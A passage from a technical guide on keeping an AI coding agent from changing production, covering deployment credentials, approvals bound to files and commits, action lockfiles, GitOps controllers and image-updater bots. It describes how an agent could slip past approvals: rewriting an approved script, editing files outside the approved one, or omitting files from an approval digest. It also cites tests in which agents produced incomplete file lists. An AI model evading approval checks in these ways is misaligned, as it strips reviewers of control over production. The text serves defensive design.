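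Buildkite, a pipeline service whose customers often run their own machines, released controls for this kind of separation in late 2026. Buildkite's *Give agents only the access they need* (its "agents" are runners, not AI systems) explains that an administrator can restrict a machine's registration token to certain job queues, so a machine with a token for the test queue can't join the deployment queue. The administrator can separately decide whether a machine's jobs may read secrets or request OIDC tokens. By default, new tokens still get full permissions on every queue.

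### Broad roles and leftover keys

A trust policy controls who can use a role, and the role's permissions control what they can do with it. The voucher fix needs a role that can put a new image on the shop's cluster, but many deployment roles can do far more because somebody gave them administrator rights to get the first deployment working. With such a role, one command that a reviewer overlooked could delete the customer database. It could also rewrite the trust policy to accept any job in the repository, which would allow every later deployment to bypass the gate. The deployment role should have no permission to change access rules. Infrastructure changes need separate roles, and a GitOps controller can remove the pipeline's need for cluster credentials.

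After moving to workload identity with a strict trust policy, teams often leave the old key in the repository's secrets, even though deployments no longer need it. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* notes that pipelines often hold long-lived credentials for cloud providers and package registries, and any of these can let a job bypass the new policy.

An old credential prolonged the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, the maker of a popular computer-vision library. According to Houwing, attackers got malicious files into the cache that the project's release workflow used, and the workflow built two releases containing a cryptocurrency miner. The attackers then uploaded two more releases themselves, using a token for PyPI, the Python package registry, that nobody had revoked. A reviewer on the release workflow could not have stopped the second pair, because those releases never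 went through it.

After switching to workload identity, the web shop should delete the old key from GitHub and disable it at the cloud provider, since copies may exist on laptops or in other repositories. Disabling the key for a week before deleting it there gives the team time to find any job that still depends on it. Each of those jobs then needs its own role and trust policy, or someone may give it a new permanent key.

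## Whether what runs is what was approved

Even if production credentials go only to an approved job, that job may deploy something the reviewer never approved. Premise 5 is that this doesn't happen. In the web shop, the reviewer approves one run of the deployment workflow. The run reads scripts and infrastructure files from the repository, downloads third-party components, and installs a container image that an earlier job built. If any of these changes after the approval but before the job uses it, the approval doesn't cover what reaches production.

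For an ordinary deployment, GitHub already mostly ensures that what runs is what was approved, because it ties each run to the commit that triggered it. A job that checks out that commit copies the repository's files as they were in that snapshot, so later pushes can't change them. What runs can still differ from what was approved if the approval isn't tied to a commit, if the job fetches the latest version of a branch, or if it uses anything from outside the repository.

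### The files behind the approved file

Some approval systems check only one file. They store its digest, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file's contents change, and compute it again just before the run. Suppose the web shop used such a system for its workflow file, which starts Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from text files. Terraform reads the shop's infrastructure directory, which loads another directory that sets what the shop's program may access. If someone edits that second directory after the approval, the workflow file's digest still matches, so the check passes and the run grants permissions that nobody approved.

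Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, gives this problem a precise form. The file that someone presents for approval is the entrypoint. The authority set is every repository file that the run's configuration leads it to read: the entrypoint itself and whatever it refers to, directly or through other files. An approval binds a file if its record would no longer match after a change to that file. If A is the authority set and S is the set of files the approval binds, then the approval is:

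- sound if S contains all of A, so that no change to a file the run reads can slip through;
- exact if S equals A, so that a change to an unrelated file doesn't end the approval either.

For tools like Terraform, which load every configuration file in a directory, the approval has to bind the list of files as well as each existing file. Otherwise, someone could change what runs by adding a file, without altering the approved ones.

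### How often those files change

Hossen searched GitHub for workflows and policy programs that rely on other files in the same repository, then traced the references by hand. This produced 20 cases from 20 public repositories, with authority sets of 2 to 44 files. Hossen then examined up to 500 commits from each repository, 5,251 in total. Of the 542 commits that changed a file in the authority set, 296 (54.6%) left the entrypoint untouched, so a check on the entrypoint alone would have missed them.

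Hossen's 95% interval for the share, which allows for differences between repositories, runs from 35.6% to 70.6%. Three repositories account for 203 of the 296 commits, including 130 from one that deploys with Terraform. Without that one, the share falls to 43.6%. The share also depends on what the workflow delegates to other files. Where charts (templates for installing software on a cluster) or infrastructure files determine what a release deploys, 145 of 184 relevant commits left the entrypoint unchanged. Where a program generates the workflow files, only one of 24 did.

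Hossen chose these repositories because their entrypoints depend on other files, so the figures don't describe a typical project. They also don't measure how often a change arrived between an approval and a run. But all the commits were ordinary development, so the study does show that a check on one file can easily miss relevant changes even when nobody is trying to evade it. On local copies of two of the repositories, Hossen also showed that an edit outside the approved file could widen a deployment's permissions or remove a review requirement without failing such a check.

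If the web shop's code-owner rule required the production team's approval only for changes to the deployment workflow file, the team would be brought in for fewer than half of the relevant commits (246 of 542) in a similar history. The rule should also cover the infrastructure directory and any charts, scripts and settings that the deployment reads.

### What an approval can bind

The table applies Hossen's counts to different kinds of approval. The approval binds the manifest, a list of files and their digests, and the checker then verifies every file on the list.

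| What the approval binds | Relevant commits it misses | How often it asks again |
|---|---|---|
| The text of a command | All 542 | Never |
| One file, the entrypoint | 296 of 542 | On 246 commits, about one in 21 |
| A set of files | None, if the set is complete | On 542 commits, about one in ten, if the set is exact |
| A manifest | None, if the list is complete | The same as for a set of files |
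| A commit | None | On every commit |

For a single deployment, binding the approval to the commit is best. It covers every file without anyone having to list them, and a new deployment needs a new approval anyway.

It doesn't suit a standing approval, which is meant to last while the repository changes. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both let a developer allow a command to run repeatedly without a prompt, and Hossen notes that these rules match only the command's text. If the web shop's developer has allowed a deployment script, a local agent can rewrite the script and then run it under the old permission. Cursor had a related flaw before version 1.3. Once a user had approved a tool server's configuration, Cursor accepted later changes to it without asking again.

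Binding the set of files would fix this, but about one commit in ten would then require a new prompt. A simpler precaution is to give no standing approval to any command that can reach production.

### Asking the agent to list the files

Someone has to work out which files an approval should bind. The agent is an obvious candidate because it has read the repository and often writes the description that the user approves. In June 2026, Hossen tested how agents handle this task, using Codex running GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off and Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent attempted each of four tasks eight times, producing a digest of all the files it selected for the approval to bind. Hossen excluded two Codex runs in which the agent had read an earlier answer stored outside its workspace, leaving 62 runs.

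In 59 of the 62 runs, the agent's set covered every file that Hossen's audit had found in the workspace. Many sets were larger than necessary, often because the agent included a whole directory. Only 24 were exact, or 40 if the entire chart directory counts as the right answer for one task.

Those totals don't show how hard the failures were to spot. For one Terraform deployment, the 16 runs produced five different sets of files. Codex chose the same 43 files every time, matching the audit. Claude Code produced four different sets in eight runs, and two of its records contained five workflow files and none of the 42 Terraform files. Both records had a correctly computed digest, so a checker that relied on either one would have accepted any change to the infrastructure.

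The agents also couldn't reliably tell when one file was enough. In a separate test, Hossen let them report that a record with room for one file was insufficient. They did so in 44 of 48 runs where the task depended on several files, but also in 15 of 16 runs where it depended on one.

Four tasks are too few to establish an error rate, and a stronger model may well do better. But the approval is supposed to restrain the agent, and even an accurate agent could, if steered, leave out the file it was about to change.

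The checker should therefore compute the digest itself and get the list from a source it can verify. Hossen suggests the deployment tool's own record of its inputs, such as a saved Terraform plan, or a manifest that people have reviewed. Another option is to bind whole directories, which causes some unnecessary prompts but is easy to maintain. An administrator still has to look for relevant files elsewhere, since two of the three tasks that involved several files had one outside the main directories.

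### Checking out the approved commit

The web shop can lose the protection of a pinned commit through one line in its workflow. If the checkout step asks for "main", it fetches whatever main contains when the job starts. Suppose the voucher fix triggers a deployment at nine, and the reviewer approves it at noon. The job would also deploy everything that people and agents had merged in those three hours. The step should instead use the commit that triggered the run:

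```yaml
- uses: actions/checkout@v7.0.1
  with:
    ref: ${{ github.sha }}
```

Workflows can also call actions (reusable components) from the same repository. *GitHub Actions の lockfile対応* (songmu, 2026) recommends starting their paths with "$/" instead of "./", so that GitHub takes the action from the commit that called it. With "./", the job uses the copy on the runner, which an earlier step may have replaced or modified.

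### Deploying the image that the commit produced

The shop's build job runs before the reviewer's approval and puts the image in a registry, a store from which the cluster later fetches it. If the deployment job specifies the image by a tag such as "shop:latest", it gets whichever image has that tag at the time. Another job with permission to write to the registry, perhaps one running the agent's code from a branch, could have moved the tag to a different image since the build.

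An image also has a digest, which depends on its contents. The build job should pass this digest to the deployment job, and the deployment job should request exactly that image:

```
registry.example/webshop/shop@sha256:<digest>
```

Deploying the approved image without rebuilding it keeps the packages inside it unchanged, provided the program doesn't download more when it starts. Rebuilding the image from the same commit after approval could produce a different program, because the build might download newer packages.

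Such drift can happen quickly, even when a configuration names an exact version. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that an MCP server in the lab of Corelight, a security company, ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, although it was pinned to a single release. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version. The launcher ignored the project's lockfile, which lists exact package versions and their digests, so it chose the dependencies again whenever it rebuilt the environment. Corelight then installed five servers from lockfiles and turned off update checks, and none of their packages changed over two weeks and 457 starts.

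This comes from one company's lab, but the mechanism would affect any build that fixes a package's version but not the versions of its dependencies. The web shop should build from a complete lockfile and update it regularly, because frozen packages miss security fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the ones the launcher would have fetched that day.

An image's digest doesn't show which source code produced it, but a signed record called an artifact attestation does. According to Hossen, GitHub's attestations record the workflow, commit and event behind a build. Before deploying, the shop can check that the attestation lists the image's digest, the approved commit and the expected build workflow.

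The check must be that specific because a job on the agent's branch could produce a genuine attestation for an image built from the agent's unreviewed code. A check that accepted any attestation from the shop's repository would accept that image, much as a loose trust policy accepts any job. Like the ticket check, the attestation check belongs outside the workflow file that the agent can edit, either in a shared deployment workflow or in the cluster.

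### Locking the actions that a workflow uses

Most workflows use actions from other people's repositories and name them by a version tag. The action's maintainer, or someone who has taken over the maintainer's account, can move that tag to different code. The web shop's workflow file wouldn't change, but the workflow's next run would execute the new code.

SC Media's *Compromised GitHub Actions re-enabled, posing supply chain risks* reports that in May 2026, two actions for managing issues and comments turned out to contain code that stole credentials, and both became unavailable. Their repositories came back online on 16 September with the malicious code still in place. Any workflow that named these actions by version tag ran the code again the next time it started. Many such workflows run daily, so a large number probably ran it within a day.

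The usual remedy was to replace the tag with a full commit identifier, which nobody can move. GitHub (2025) began letting administrators enforce this in August 2025. But an action can call other actions, and its author may have named those by tag. *github actions package manager* (2025) points out that the only way to find these nested actions was to read each action's source by hand.

Volunteers built tools that recorded the whole chain and checked it during a run. According to *community tools bring lockfile support to github actions* (2025), the check ran as a workflow step after the runner had already downloaded the actions, so an action's cleanup code could still run even if the check failed. Only GitHub could check the actions before the job started.

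GitHub now does this with the workflow lockfiles it released in October. According to GitHub (2026), they are available on the Free, Team and Enterprise Cloud plans. A command-line extension finds every action a workflow uses, including nested ones, and records their commits in "actions.lock". Once a workflow is in the lockfile, GitHub requires an entry for each of its actions and runs the recorded commit even if the tag has moved. Administrators can make lockfiles compulsory for a repository, an organisation or an enterprise.

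The extension makes the workflow file easier to read. In an example from *Lock your GitHub Actions* (van Kemenade, 2026), it replaces a 40-character commit identifier with "v7.0.1" and keeps the identifier in the lockfile.

This also moves a security decision into another file, the situation Hossen studied. An agent could change which commit an action uses by editing "actions.lock" without touching the workflow file. The lockfile is in the workflow directory, so a code-owner rule for the whole directory covers it, but a rule that names only the deployment workflow doesn't. The shop's shared deployment workflow needs separate attention because, according to songmu, some rules for publishers of actions and reusable workflows are still under discussion.

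GitHub warns that a lockfile doesn't determine whether an action is safe. If the shop had locked one of the compromised actions at a malicious commit, every run would have used that commit. Someone therefore has to review an action before locking it and again at each update. Dependabot, GitHub's update service, can propose a new version and the matching lockfile entry in one pull request. By default it now waits three days before proposing a newly released version, which gives other people time to discover a malicious one.

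## How a GitOps controller pulls approved state

A strict trust policy supports premise 4 by giving production credentials to only one approved job, while pull-based GitOps gives no pipeline job any credentials for the cluster. A GitOps controller, a program running in or beside the cluster, reads the desired state of production from a configuration repository and changes the cluster to match. The pipeline's last step is to update that repository.

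### Where the idea came from

In 2017, the software company Weaveworks began calling its way of managing infrastructure "GitOps". That August, Governor (2017) explained the term as "operations by pull request" in *Oh Hai GitOps. What is GitOps?*. Lunar's engineering blog credits the term to Alexis Richardson, Weaveworks' chief executive. Weaveworks applied the idea to Kubernetes, a system that runs containers on a cluster according to text files called manifests.

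Weaveworks wanted to make production easier to change. In *GitOps*, a September talk to a Kubernetes meetup, Dmitrichenko (2017) presented the approach as a way for any developer who knew Git to join a team and ship a new program, with Git keeping a record of every change. An organisation that wants to restrain an agent has nearly the opposite aim, so it can't assume that GitOps will restrict anything by default.

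OpenGitOps, a standards project whose founding members include Amazon, GitHub, Red Hat and Weaveworks, has set out four principles. According to its *1.0 announcement*, the principles had 34 co-authors.

1. Declarative: files describe the state the system should be in.
2. Versioned and immutable: the store keeps a complete history of that description, and nobody can alter past versions.
3. Pulled automatically: software fetches the description from the store.
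4. Continuously reconciled: software keeps observing the real system and tries to make it match the description.

None of the four requires anyone's approval. If an unreviewed commit reaches the branch a controller tracks, the controller treats it as the desired state, like any other commit.

### Push and pull

In a push deployment, a process outside the cluster, usually a pipeline job, connects to the cluster and changes it, so that process needs a credential that can change production. In a pull deployment, the controller fetches the desired state and makes the change, so the controller holds that credential.

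A GitHub workflow that reads manifests from a repository and applies them to the cluster is push-based, even though the manifests are kept in Git. The web shop's deployment workflow is also push-based. A pipeline like this acts only when it runs. According to Stakater's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it won't detect or correct drift, meaning differences that arise later between the cluster and the files.

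People use "GitOps" for both push-based and pull-based deployment. CNCF (2025), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes both as GitOps, although push doesn't fit OpenGitOps' third principle. An administrator who hears that a team "uses GitOps" should therefore ask where the cluster credential is kept.

According to AWS's *Problem to solve*, a push pipeline can deploy to physical and virtual machines as well as to Kubernetes, using tools that developers already know, but the organisation has to open its firewall to the pipeline. Akamai's *Push vs pull based architecture in GitOps* lists extra complexity outside Kubernetes as a drawback of pull.

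### One deployment through Argo CD

Argo CD and Flux are two widely used GitOps controllers for Kubernetes. Suppose the web shop's cluster runs Kubernetes, and the shop moves its manifests into a separate configuration repository. The main manifest identifies the shop's image by digest, so deploying the voucher fix means changing one line:

```yaml
image: registry.example/webshop/shop@sha256:<digest>
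```

With Argo CD, the deployment goes as follows:

1. A developer merges the fix into the application repository. The build job uploads a new image and opens a pull request in the configuration repository with the new digest.
2. Someone merges that pull request. Argo CD finds the new commit at its next check.
3. Argo CD's repository server fetches the files and renders them, which means turning any templates into complete manifests.
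4. The application controller, another part of Argo CD, compares the manifests with the live cluster. The cluster is running the old image, so the controller marks the shop "OutOfSync".
5. If automatic sync is on, Argo CD applies the manifests and Kubernetes starts the new image. If it is off, nothing changes until someone starts a sync by hand.

Argo CD checks the repository every two to three minutes by default, according to its *Automated Sync Policy*. Amazon's managed version checks every six minutes, according to AWS's *Argo CD concepts*. GitHub can also notify Argo CD of a new commit so that it checks sooner. According to Argo CD's *Security*, Argo CD doesn't trust the contents of these notifications and uses them only to decide which applications to refresh. A forged notification could therefore make Argo CD check the repository early but couldn't determine what it deploys.

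Argo CD's ordinary rollback doesn't work while automatic sync is on, so to withdraw the voucher fix, the shop reverts the commit in the configuration repository and Argo CD applies the result. Albrechtsen, Mauro and Worm, who used Argo CD to run a security competition, count this as a benefit of GitOps in *GitOps for Capture the Flag Platforms* (2026), since reverting a commit restores any earlier version. An agent that can commit to the tracked branch could also roll back a deployment this way.

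### The same deployment through Flux

In the cluster, a GitRepository object specifies which repository and branch Flux fetches, and a Kustomization object specifies which directory it applies. According to Flux's *Kustomization*, when the branch has a new commit, Flux builds the manifests, validates them against the Kubernetes API and applies them. It can then check that the new version is running properly before reporting success.

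Flux compares the cluster with the manifests at a set interval, even if nobody has committed anything. It does this with a dry run against the cluster, then corrects any differences.

In this loop, Flux never waits for a person to approve a commit. An operator can suspend a Kustomization to stop Flux from applying new commits, but this also stops drift correction. When the operator resumes it, Flux applies the latest version, including everything people and agents merged in the meantime. Suspension is useful during an outage but is a poor substitute for approving each deployment.

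### Changes made directly on the cluster

Suppose an engineer, or a local agent using the engineer's login, changes the shop's network port directly on the cluster. CNCF's *Solving configuration drift using GitOps with Argo CD* (2020) uses a similar example. Argo CD notices the difference and displays it, but by default it doesn't undo the change, even with automatic sync on. An administrator has to turn on self-healing separately:

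```yaml
syncPolicy:
  automated:
    prune: false
    selfHeal: true
```

The other setting, pruning, determines whether the controller deletes an object from the cluster after someone removes it from the repository. Argo CD leaves pruning off by default as a safety measure, while Flux requires the administrator to choose whether to turn it on.

| Controller and settings | New commit on the tracked branch | Direct change to an object on the cluster | Object removed from the repository |
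|---|---|---|---|
| Argo CD, manual sync | Waits for a person | Stays until someone syncs | Stays unless someone syncs with pruning selected |
| Argo CD, automatic sync with default settings | Goes live after the next check | Usually stays until the next commit | Stays |
| Argo CD, automatic sync with self-healing and pruning | Goes live after the next check | Argo CD reverts it, by default after about five seconds | Argo CD deletes it |
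| Flux, running | Goes live after the next check | Flux reverts it at the next interval | Flux deletes it if pruning is on |
| Flux, suspended | Waits until someone resumes Flux | Stays until someone resumes Flux | Stays until someone resumes Flux |

Pruning matters more when agents edit the repository. If an agent removes a manifest that looks unused and someone merges the change, the controller could delete a live service or the volume that holds its data. Flux lets administrators exempt individual objects from pruning, and its documentation suggests doing so for storage volumes.

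Drift correction has limits as a defence. Flux's *Core Concepts* says that direct changes will be "promptly reverted", but Flux's example production configuration checks for drift only once an hour. CNCF's claim that Argo CD "completely" eliminates drift in Kubernetes applications is also too strong. The controller corrects objects that the repository describes. If an agent used a cluster login to start a new program, Flux wouldn't remove it, because Flux prunes only objects that it applied earlier.

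Reverting a setting doesn't undo its effects. At PocketOS, a controller might have recreated the deleted storage volume, but the new one would have been empty. Someone with enough rights on the cluster can also set Flux to ignore a particular object. Keeping cluster logins away from agents, as with any other production credential, is better protection against direct changes.

### Who holds which credential

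The table compares the web shop's earlier push arrangement, which used temporary credentials and a protected environment, with a controller that runs inside the production cluster.

| Permission | Under push | Under pull |
|---|---|---|
| Push code to the application repository | Developers and the agent | The same |
| Upload images to the registry | The build job | The same |
| Propose a change to the configuration repository | Not needed | The build job and the production team |
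| Merge into the configuration repository | Not needed | The production team |
| Read the configuration repository | Not needed | The controller, with a read-only token |
| Change the cluster | The approved deployment job, for a short time | The controller, permanently |
| Change the database and network at the cloud provider | The infrastructure job | The same |
| Log in to the cluster in an emergency | An engineer, for an hour, after a second person agrees | The same |

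If the organization configures pull-based deployment this way, the agent can ordinarily change the cluster only through a commit on the tracked branch. The agent can rewrite the deployment workflow on its own branch, but no job in that repository has a cluster credential.

Argo CD's documentation describes a pipeline that commits and pushes directly to the repository Argo CD tracks. With automatic sync on, anyone who holds a token that can do this can change production. If the token were stored as a repository secret, it would be as exposed to the agent as a cluster key stored there. The build job should instead have a token that can open pull requests but can't merge them or push to the tracked branch.

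Flux also supports "Gitless GitOps", in which developers still work in Git but the controller reads the finished configuration from a container registry. Production then keeps working if the Git server is down. But anyone who can publish configuration to that registry can change production, so the shop would have to restrict the publishing job as strictly as it restricted the deployment job.

### With automatic sync, the merge is the gate

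Once a controller deploys changes, GitHub's production environment can no longer block a merged change from reaching the cluster, because its reviewers and ban on self-review apply to GitHub jobs and the controller isn't one. IT Revolution's *How to use GitOps* describes the usual result, in which automation deploys the change after someone approves the merge request. Premises 1 and 2 therefore depend on who can approve and merge changes in the configuration repository, and on that repository's branch protection.

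Using a separate configuration repository can be an improvement because it gives the web shop a second human decision after the code review. A branch rule on that repository can require several approvals, while GitHub's rule for environments lets any one listed reviewer approve a deployment. The separate repository helps most if the shop has a private repository on GitHub's Team plan, where it can't require reviewers for an environment.

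But if the shop keeps its manifests in the application repository and has the controller track the main branch, a single merge can change both the code and the manifests. The person who reviews the code then also approves the deployment, so an administrator who believed GitOps had added a gate would have removed one.

The shop can keep deployment a separate decision by using Argo CD's manual sync. Argo CD's documentation mentions a case in which one user commits several changes and another syncs them later, but manual sync alone doesn't require a second person. To require one, the shop has to give sync permission only to release managers who don't direct agents, and keep their logins off machines where agents run.

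A release manager should also check which commit a sync will apply. In a sample log from Argo CD, an administrator syncs to "HEAD", the latest commit. Such a sync would include anything merged since the manager's review, as would a deployment job that checks out "main".

### Files that control the controller

For premise 3, pull-based deployment makes the pipeline definition much less dangerous, but it introduces new files that have a similar function. The line that turns on automatic sync can be in a manifest, and so can Flux's setting for suspending a Kustomization. Flux can also manage its own installation from a repository.

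If the agent can change the controller's settings, it may be able to switch sync from manual to automatic or point the controller at another branch. The change would still need a merge, but a reviewer might take it for routine configuration. The shop should keep these settings in a repository the agent can't write to, separate from the manifests that agents help maintain.

Premise 5 also needs attention, because files outside the tracked repository may affect what is deployed. Argo CD's list of permitted repositories restricts only the first repository it fetches. Templates there can refer to templates elsewhere, and someone who can edit those can change what reaches the cluster without a commit on the tracked branch. Hossen found the same problem with approvals that cover one file. The shop can avoid it by copying outside templates into the configuration repository or referring to them by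 an exact, unchangeable version.

Pull-based deployment does not help establish premise 7. An approver can learn almost nothing about the voucher fix from a pull request that replaces one digest with another, unless it links to the code and its review.

### Whether pull keeps credentials safer

Advocates of pull often argue from premise 4. DZone's *Why is a PULL vs a PUSH pipeline important* argues that a push pipeline may expose credentials outside the cluster and that, even with secured scripts, the pipeline works outside the cluster's "trust domain". codecentric's *Kubernetes deployment concepts* replies that a push pipeline can avoid stored credentials by using a proper secrets management system.

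codecentric is right that the comparison should be with a well-configured pipeline. If the web shop already uses workload identity and a strict trust policy, it has no permanent key to steal, and switching to pull gains it less than the advocates suggest. It still gains something. Under push, the approved job has cluster credentials while it runs commands from the workflow file, and perhaps scripts that an agent edited. Under pull, those commands run in the pipeline without any cluster credentials. In Argo CD, even the repository server, which runs tools on the repository's contents, has no Kubernetes permissions.

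In exchange, the shop gets a permanent, powerful credential inside the cluster. By default, Argo CD's role is equivalent to a cluster administrator's, and Flux applies manifests under the cluster administrator account. A default installation could therefore do far more than a deployment job allowed only to replace the shop's image. One merged manifest could give a new account full access to the cluster, and a flaw in the controller would be equally serious.

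Both projects document ways to reduce this. Argo CD needs to read the whole cluster, but an administrator can limit where it writes. Flux can apply each Kustomization under a restricted account, so a manifest fails if it would change anything outside the shop's section of the cluster. If a Kustomization doesn't name an account, Flux uses the administrator's unless someone has set a different default, so the shop should set one. Flux's example of a restricted account still allows every action within its section, including deletion, and the shop could narrow that too.

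Some companies run one Argo CD installation for several clusters, which gives up part of the benefit of pulling. Argo CD stores a credential for each outside cluster, and since version 2.4, adding a cluster that runs Kubernetes 1.24 or later has created a token that doesn't expire. On Amazon's Kubernetes service, Argo CD uses cloud roles instead. If the shop managed production from its staging cluster this way, anyone who took over staging might get the production token. Running a separate controller inside production avoids storing that token elsewhere.

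### When the controller reverts a good fix

Self-healing in Argo CD treats every difference from the repository as an error. Suppose the shop is failing under heavy traffic, and the engineer on call doubles the number of running copies directly on the cluster. If the manifest still specifies the old number, Argo CD may reverse the change seconds later. The engineer then has to get a commit approved during the outage or stop the controller.

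For predictable cases, administrators can exclude fields from correction. Flux's documentation gives the example of the number of copies, which an automatic scaling tool may need to change. The exclusion should name the objects it covers, since Flux otherwise applies it to everything in the Kustomization.

For other emergencies, the engineer can suspend Flux. However, if the repository explicitly sets "suspend: false", the controller can overwrite the engineer's change and start again, so the Flux project recommends leaving that line out. The shop also needs an alert for a controller that stays suspended, because it won't correct drift or apply new commits, including security fixes.

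codecentric raises a related problem, which is that a controller changes the environment it runs in. If a commit breaks the controller or the cluster beneath it, the controller may be unable to apply the commit that would repair it. The shop therefore needs a way into the cluster that doesn't depend on the controller. That login can also bypass every review on the configuration repository, which is why the second person's agreement and the one-hour limit matter as much under pull as under push.

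## Protecting the configuration repository and the controller

When automatic sync is on, write access to the branch that a GitOps controller tracks is enough to change production. Some organisations want this. Kartverket, Norway's mapping agency, describes its platform to developers as "add a file to a repo and it gets deployed to the cluster". The web shop wants its agent to write application code but not to change production, so it has to prevent both the agent and any program that would commit on the agent's behalf from writing to the tracked branch.

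### A separate repository with its own owners

GitHub grants write access per repository, not per directory. If the shop's manifests are in the same repository as its code, an agent that can fix the voucher bug can also propose manifest changes, and may be able to merge them. If the manifests are in a separate configuration repository, the shop can deny the agent write access to that repository.

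The usual arguments for keeping code and manifests in separate repositories are about convenience. Argo CD's *Best Practices* highly recommends it because a change to a manifest shouldn't have to trigger a build, and because the history is easier to audit. Red Hat (2025) recommends it for every organisation, since code and manifests change at different times and often belong to different teams. Codefresh's vendor guide, *Argo CD Best Practices*, gives the reason most important here, that separation limits who can commit changes that reach production. An organisation that split its repositories for tidiness may have given the same engineering team, including the agent's account, write access to both, in which case the split does not restrain the agent.

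The shop's configuration repository needs these settings:

- The agent's account has read access at most. If the agent needs to suggest a manifest change, such as more memory for the shop, it can do so from a fork.
- The tracked branch accepts only pull requests that a named owner on the production team has approved. As with pipeline files, the list of owners needs an owner too.
- A new commit on a pull request cancels earlier approvals.
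- The rules apply to administrators, and no bot can bypass them.

Administrators often give up the ban on bypasses first, because it blocks automation that people find useful.

### Image updaters and promotion bots

An image updater watches a container registry and updates the manifests when a new version of an image appears. In the example from Flux's *Image Update Automations*, the updater picks the latest version in the range "5.0.x" and commits the change to main. Unless an administrator names a different branch, the updater pushes to the branch it checked out, which is often the one the controller tracks.

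Argo CD Image Updater, a separate program, updates the image versions that Argo CD deploys. Its *Update methods* describes two ways to do this. The first commits the change to Git, by default to the branch Argo CD tracks. The second edits the Application, the object that specifies what Argo CD deploys and where. Branch protection can't stop the second method because it makes no commit.

A promotion bot moves a version from one environment to the next. For example, once the voucher fix passes its tests in staging, the bot might open a pull request that copies the image's digest into the production manifest. Some bots also merge the pull request when its checks pass.

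Suppose the shop requires human review on both repositories and uses automatic sync. Without an updater, two people decide whether the agent's voucher fix reaches customers. A colleague reviews and merges the code, and someone on the production team approves and merges the pull request for the new image.

If an updater can commit to the tracked branch, the production team has no part in the release. The colleague makes the only human decision by merging the code. The build job then uploads the image, the updater commits the new version, and Argo CD deploys it.

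If the application repository doesn't require a review either, the agent can merge its own fix and get it into production without a human decision, even though it has no access to the configuration repository.

Image updaters respond to new images, not to merges, so if a job on the agent's branch can publish an image that matches the updater's rule, unreviewed code could go live before anyone merges it. Limiting the updater to a version range doesn't prevent this, since whoever publishes the image chooses its version number. The shop should allow only the build job on main to publish to the part of the registry that the updater watches.

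The table shows how many human decisions could have stopped the fix. Unless a row mentions branches, only the build job on main can publish images.

| How the new image gets into production | If main requires a review | If main requires no review |
|---|---|---|
| The build job or updater opens a pull request, and the production team merges it | Two | One |
| A promotion bot merges its own pull request when the checks pass | One | None |
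| An updater commits to the tracked branch | One | None |
| An updater edits the Application directly | One | None |
| An updater commits images that jobs on any branch can publish | None | None |

### Keeping the bots without the bypass

Branch protection should reject an updater's direct push. The quickest way to get the updater working again is to let it bypass the rules, but this gives it far more power than it needs. Flux's updater changes only the fields that someone has marked in the manifests, but its credential could be used to commit anything. The cluster would also hold a credential that can write to the configuration repository, although the controller only needs to read it. Flux allows the same SSH key to both push and sign commits, which saves some setup but means that anyone who stole the key could do both.

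Instead, the updater can push to a branch that the controller doesn't track. On GitLab, Flux can open a merge request in the same step. On GitHub, a small workflow could open the pull request, and someone on the production team would merge it. By default, Flux overwrites the branch each time it makes an update, so a pull request may end up containing a newer image than the one the team approved. New commits therefore have to cancel earlier approvals.

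Octopus Deploy, a deployment-software company, recommends using automatic sync with Argo CD's updater so that each new image deploys immediately. Its guide *Argo CD the right way* also lists turning off automatic sync as a common mistake. This advice is sensible only if the team properly scrutinizes changes before merging them.

The shop can still fully automate staging. An updater commits each new image to the staging manifests, and production changes only through a pull request that copies the digest from staging after it has run there. The two environments should use separate repositories, or at least separate branches with their own rules, because otherwise an updater that can bypass the staging rules could also change production.

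The production team may object to approving every small fix. An organization that deploys twenty times a day might reasonably decide that one careful code review is enough. In that case, the review on main has to be compulsory, the person who asked the agent for the change can't be the reviewer, and reviewers need to know that they are approving a deployment.

Argo CD's Source Hydrator turns templates into finished manifests and commits them, so a reviewer can see exactly what the cluster will receive. According to InfoQ's *Argo CD 3.5 Tightens Supply Chain Security with Internal mTLS* (2026), teams can now keep the templates and the finished manifests in different repositories with different access rules. But anyone who can edit the templates can change production unless a person reviews the finished manifests before Argo CD applies them.

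### What the controller will deploy

If a bad commit does reach the tracked branch, the controller's own settings can limit the damage. Argo CD groups Applications into projects. A project lists the repositories its Applications may use, the clusters and namespaces (sections of a cluster) they may deploy to, and the kinds of object they may create. The web shop's project could look like this:

```yaml
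apiVersion: argoproj.io/v1alpha1
kind: AppProject
metadata:
  name: shop
  namespace: argocd
spec:
  sourceRepos:
    - https://github.com/webshop/config.git
  destinations:
    - server: https://kubernetes.default.svc
      namespace: shop
  namespaceResourceWhitelist:
    - group: apps
      kind: Deployment
    - group: ""
      kind: Service
  destinationServiceAccounts:
    - server: https://kubernetes.default.svc
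      namespace: shop
      defaultServiceAccount: shop-deployer
```

With this project, a merged manifest can change the shop's program and its network address, but it can't create a storage volume or give an account new permissions. The project has to be this specific because Argo CD's built-in "default" project initially allows every source, destination and kind of object. A sample project in Argo CD's documentation also allows any repository.

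Argo CD's *Declarative Setup* warns that if a project can deploy to the namespace where Argo CD itself runs, its Applications have administrator-level access, so only administrators should be allowed to push to that project's repositories. An agent that helps maintain manifests in such a repository could change the controller's rules with a single merged commit.

Argo CD enforces these limits itself, so they are only as reliable as Argo CD. By default, it applies every Application with its own permissions, which have to be broad enough for the Application that needs the most access. Argo CD's *Application Sync using impersonation* says that projects aren't secure enough on their own, because someone who compromised Argo CD could easily gain administrator access to the cluster.

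Service-account impersonation reduces this exposure. Argo CD applies each Application under a restricted Kubernetes account, "shop-deployer" in the sample, and Kubernetes refuses anything that account is not permitted to do. Flux can restrict each Kustomization in the same way. Argo CD's controller still needs permission to act as those accounts, so a takeover of Argo CD remains serious.

The feature is off by default and is in beta as of version 3.5, which reached the release-candidate stage in June 2026. Argo CD's *v3.4 to 3.5* explains that, starting with that version, the feature also covers actions people take through the web interface, including viewing logs and deleting objects. An administrator who turns impersonation on should also leave its enforcement setting on. If enforcement is off, Argo CD uses its own account for any Application that has no matching restricted account.

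### When a sync can happen, and who can start it

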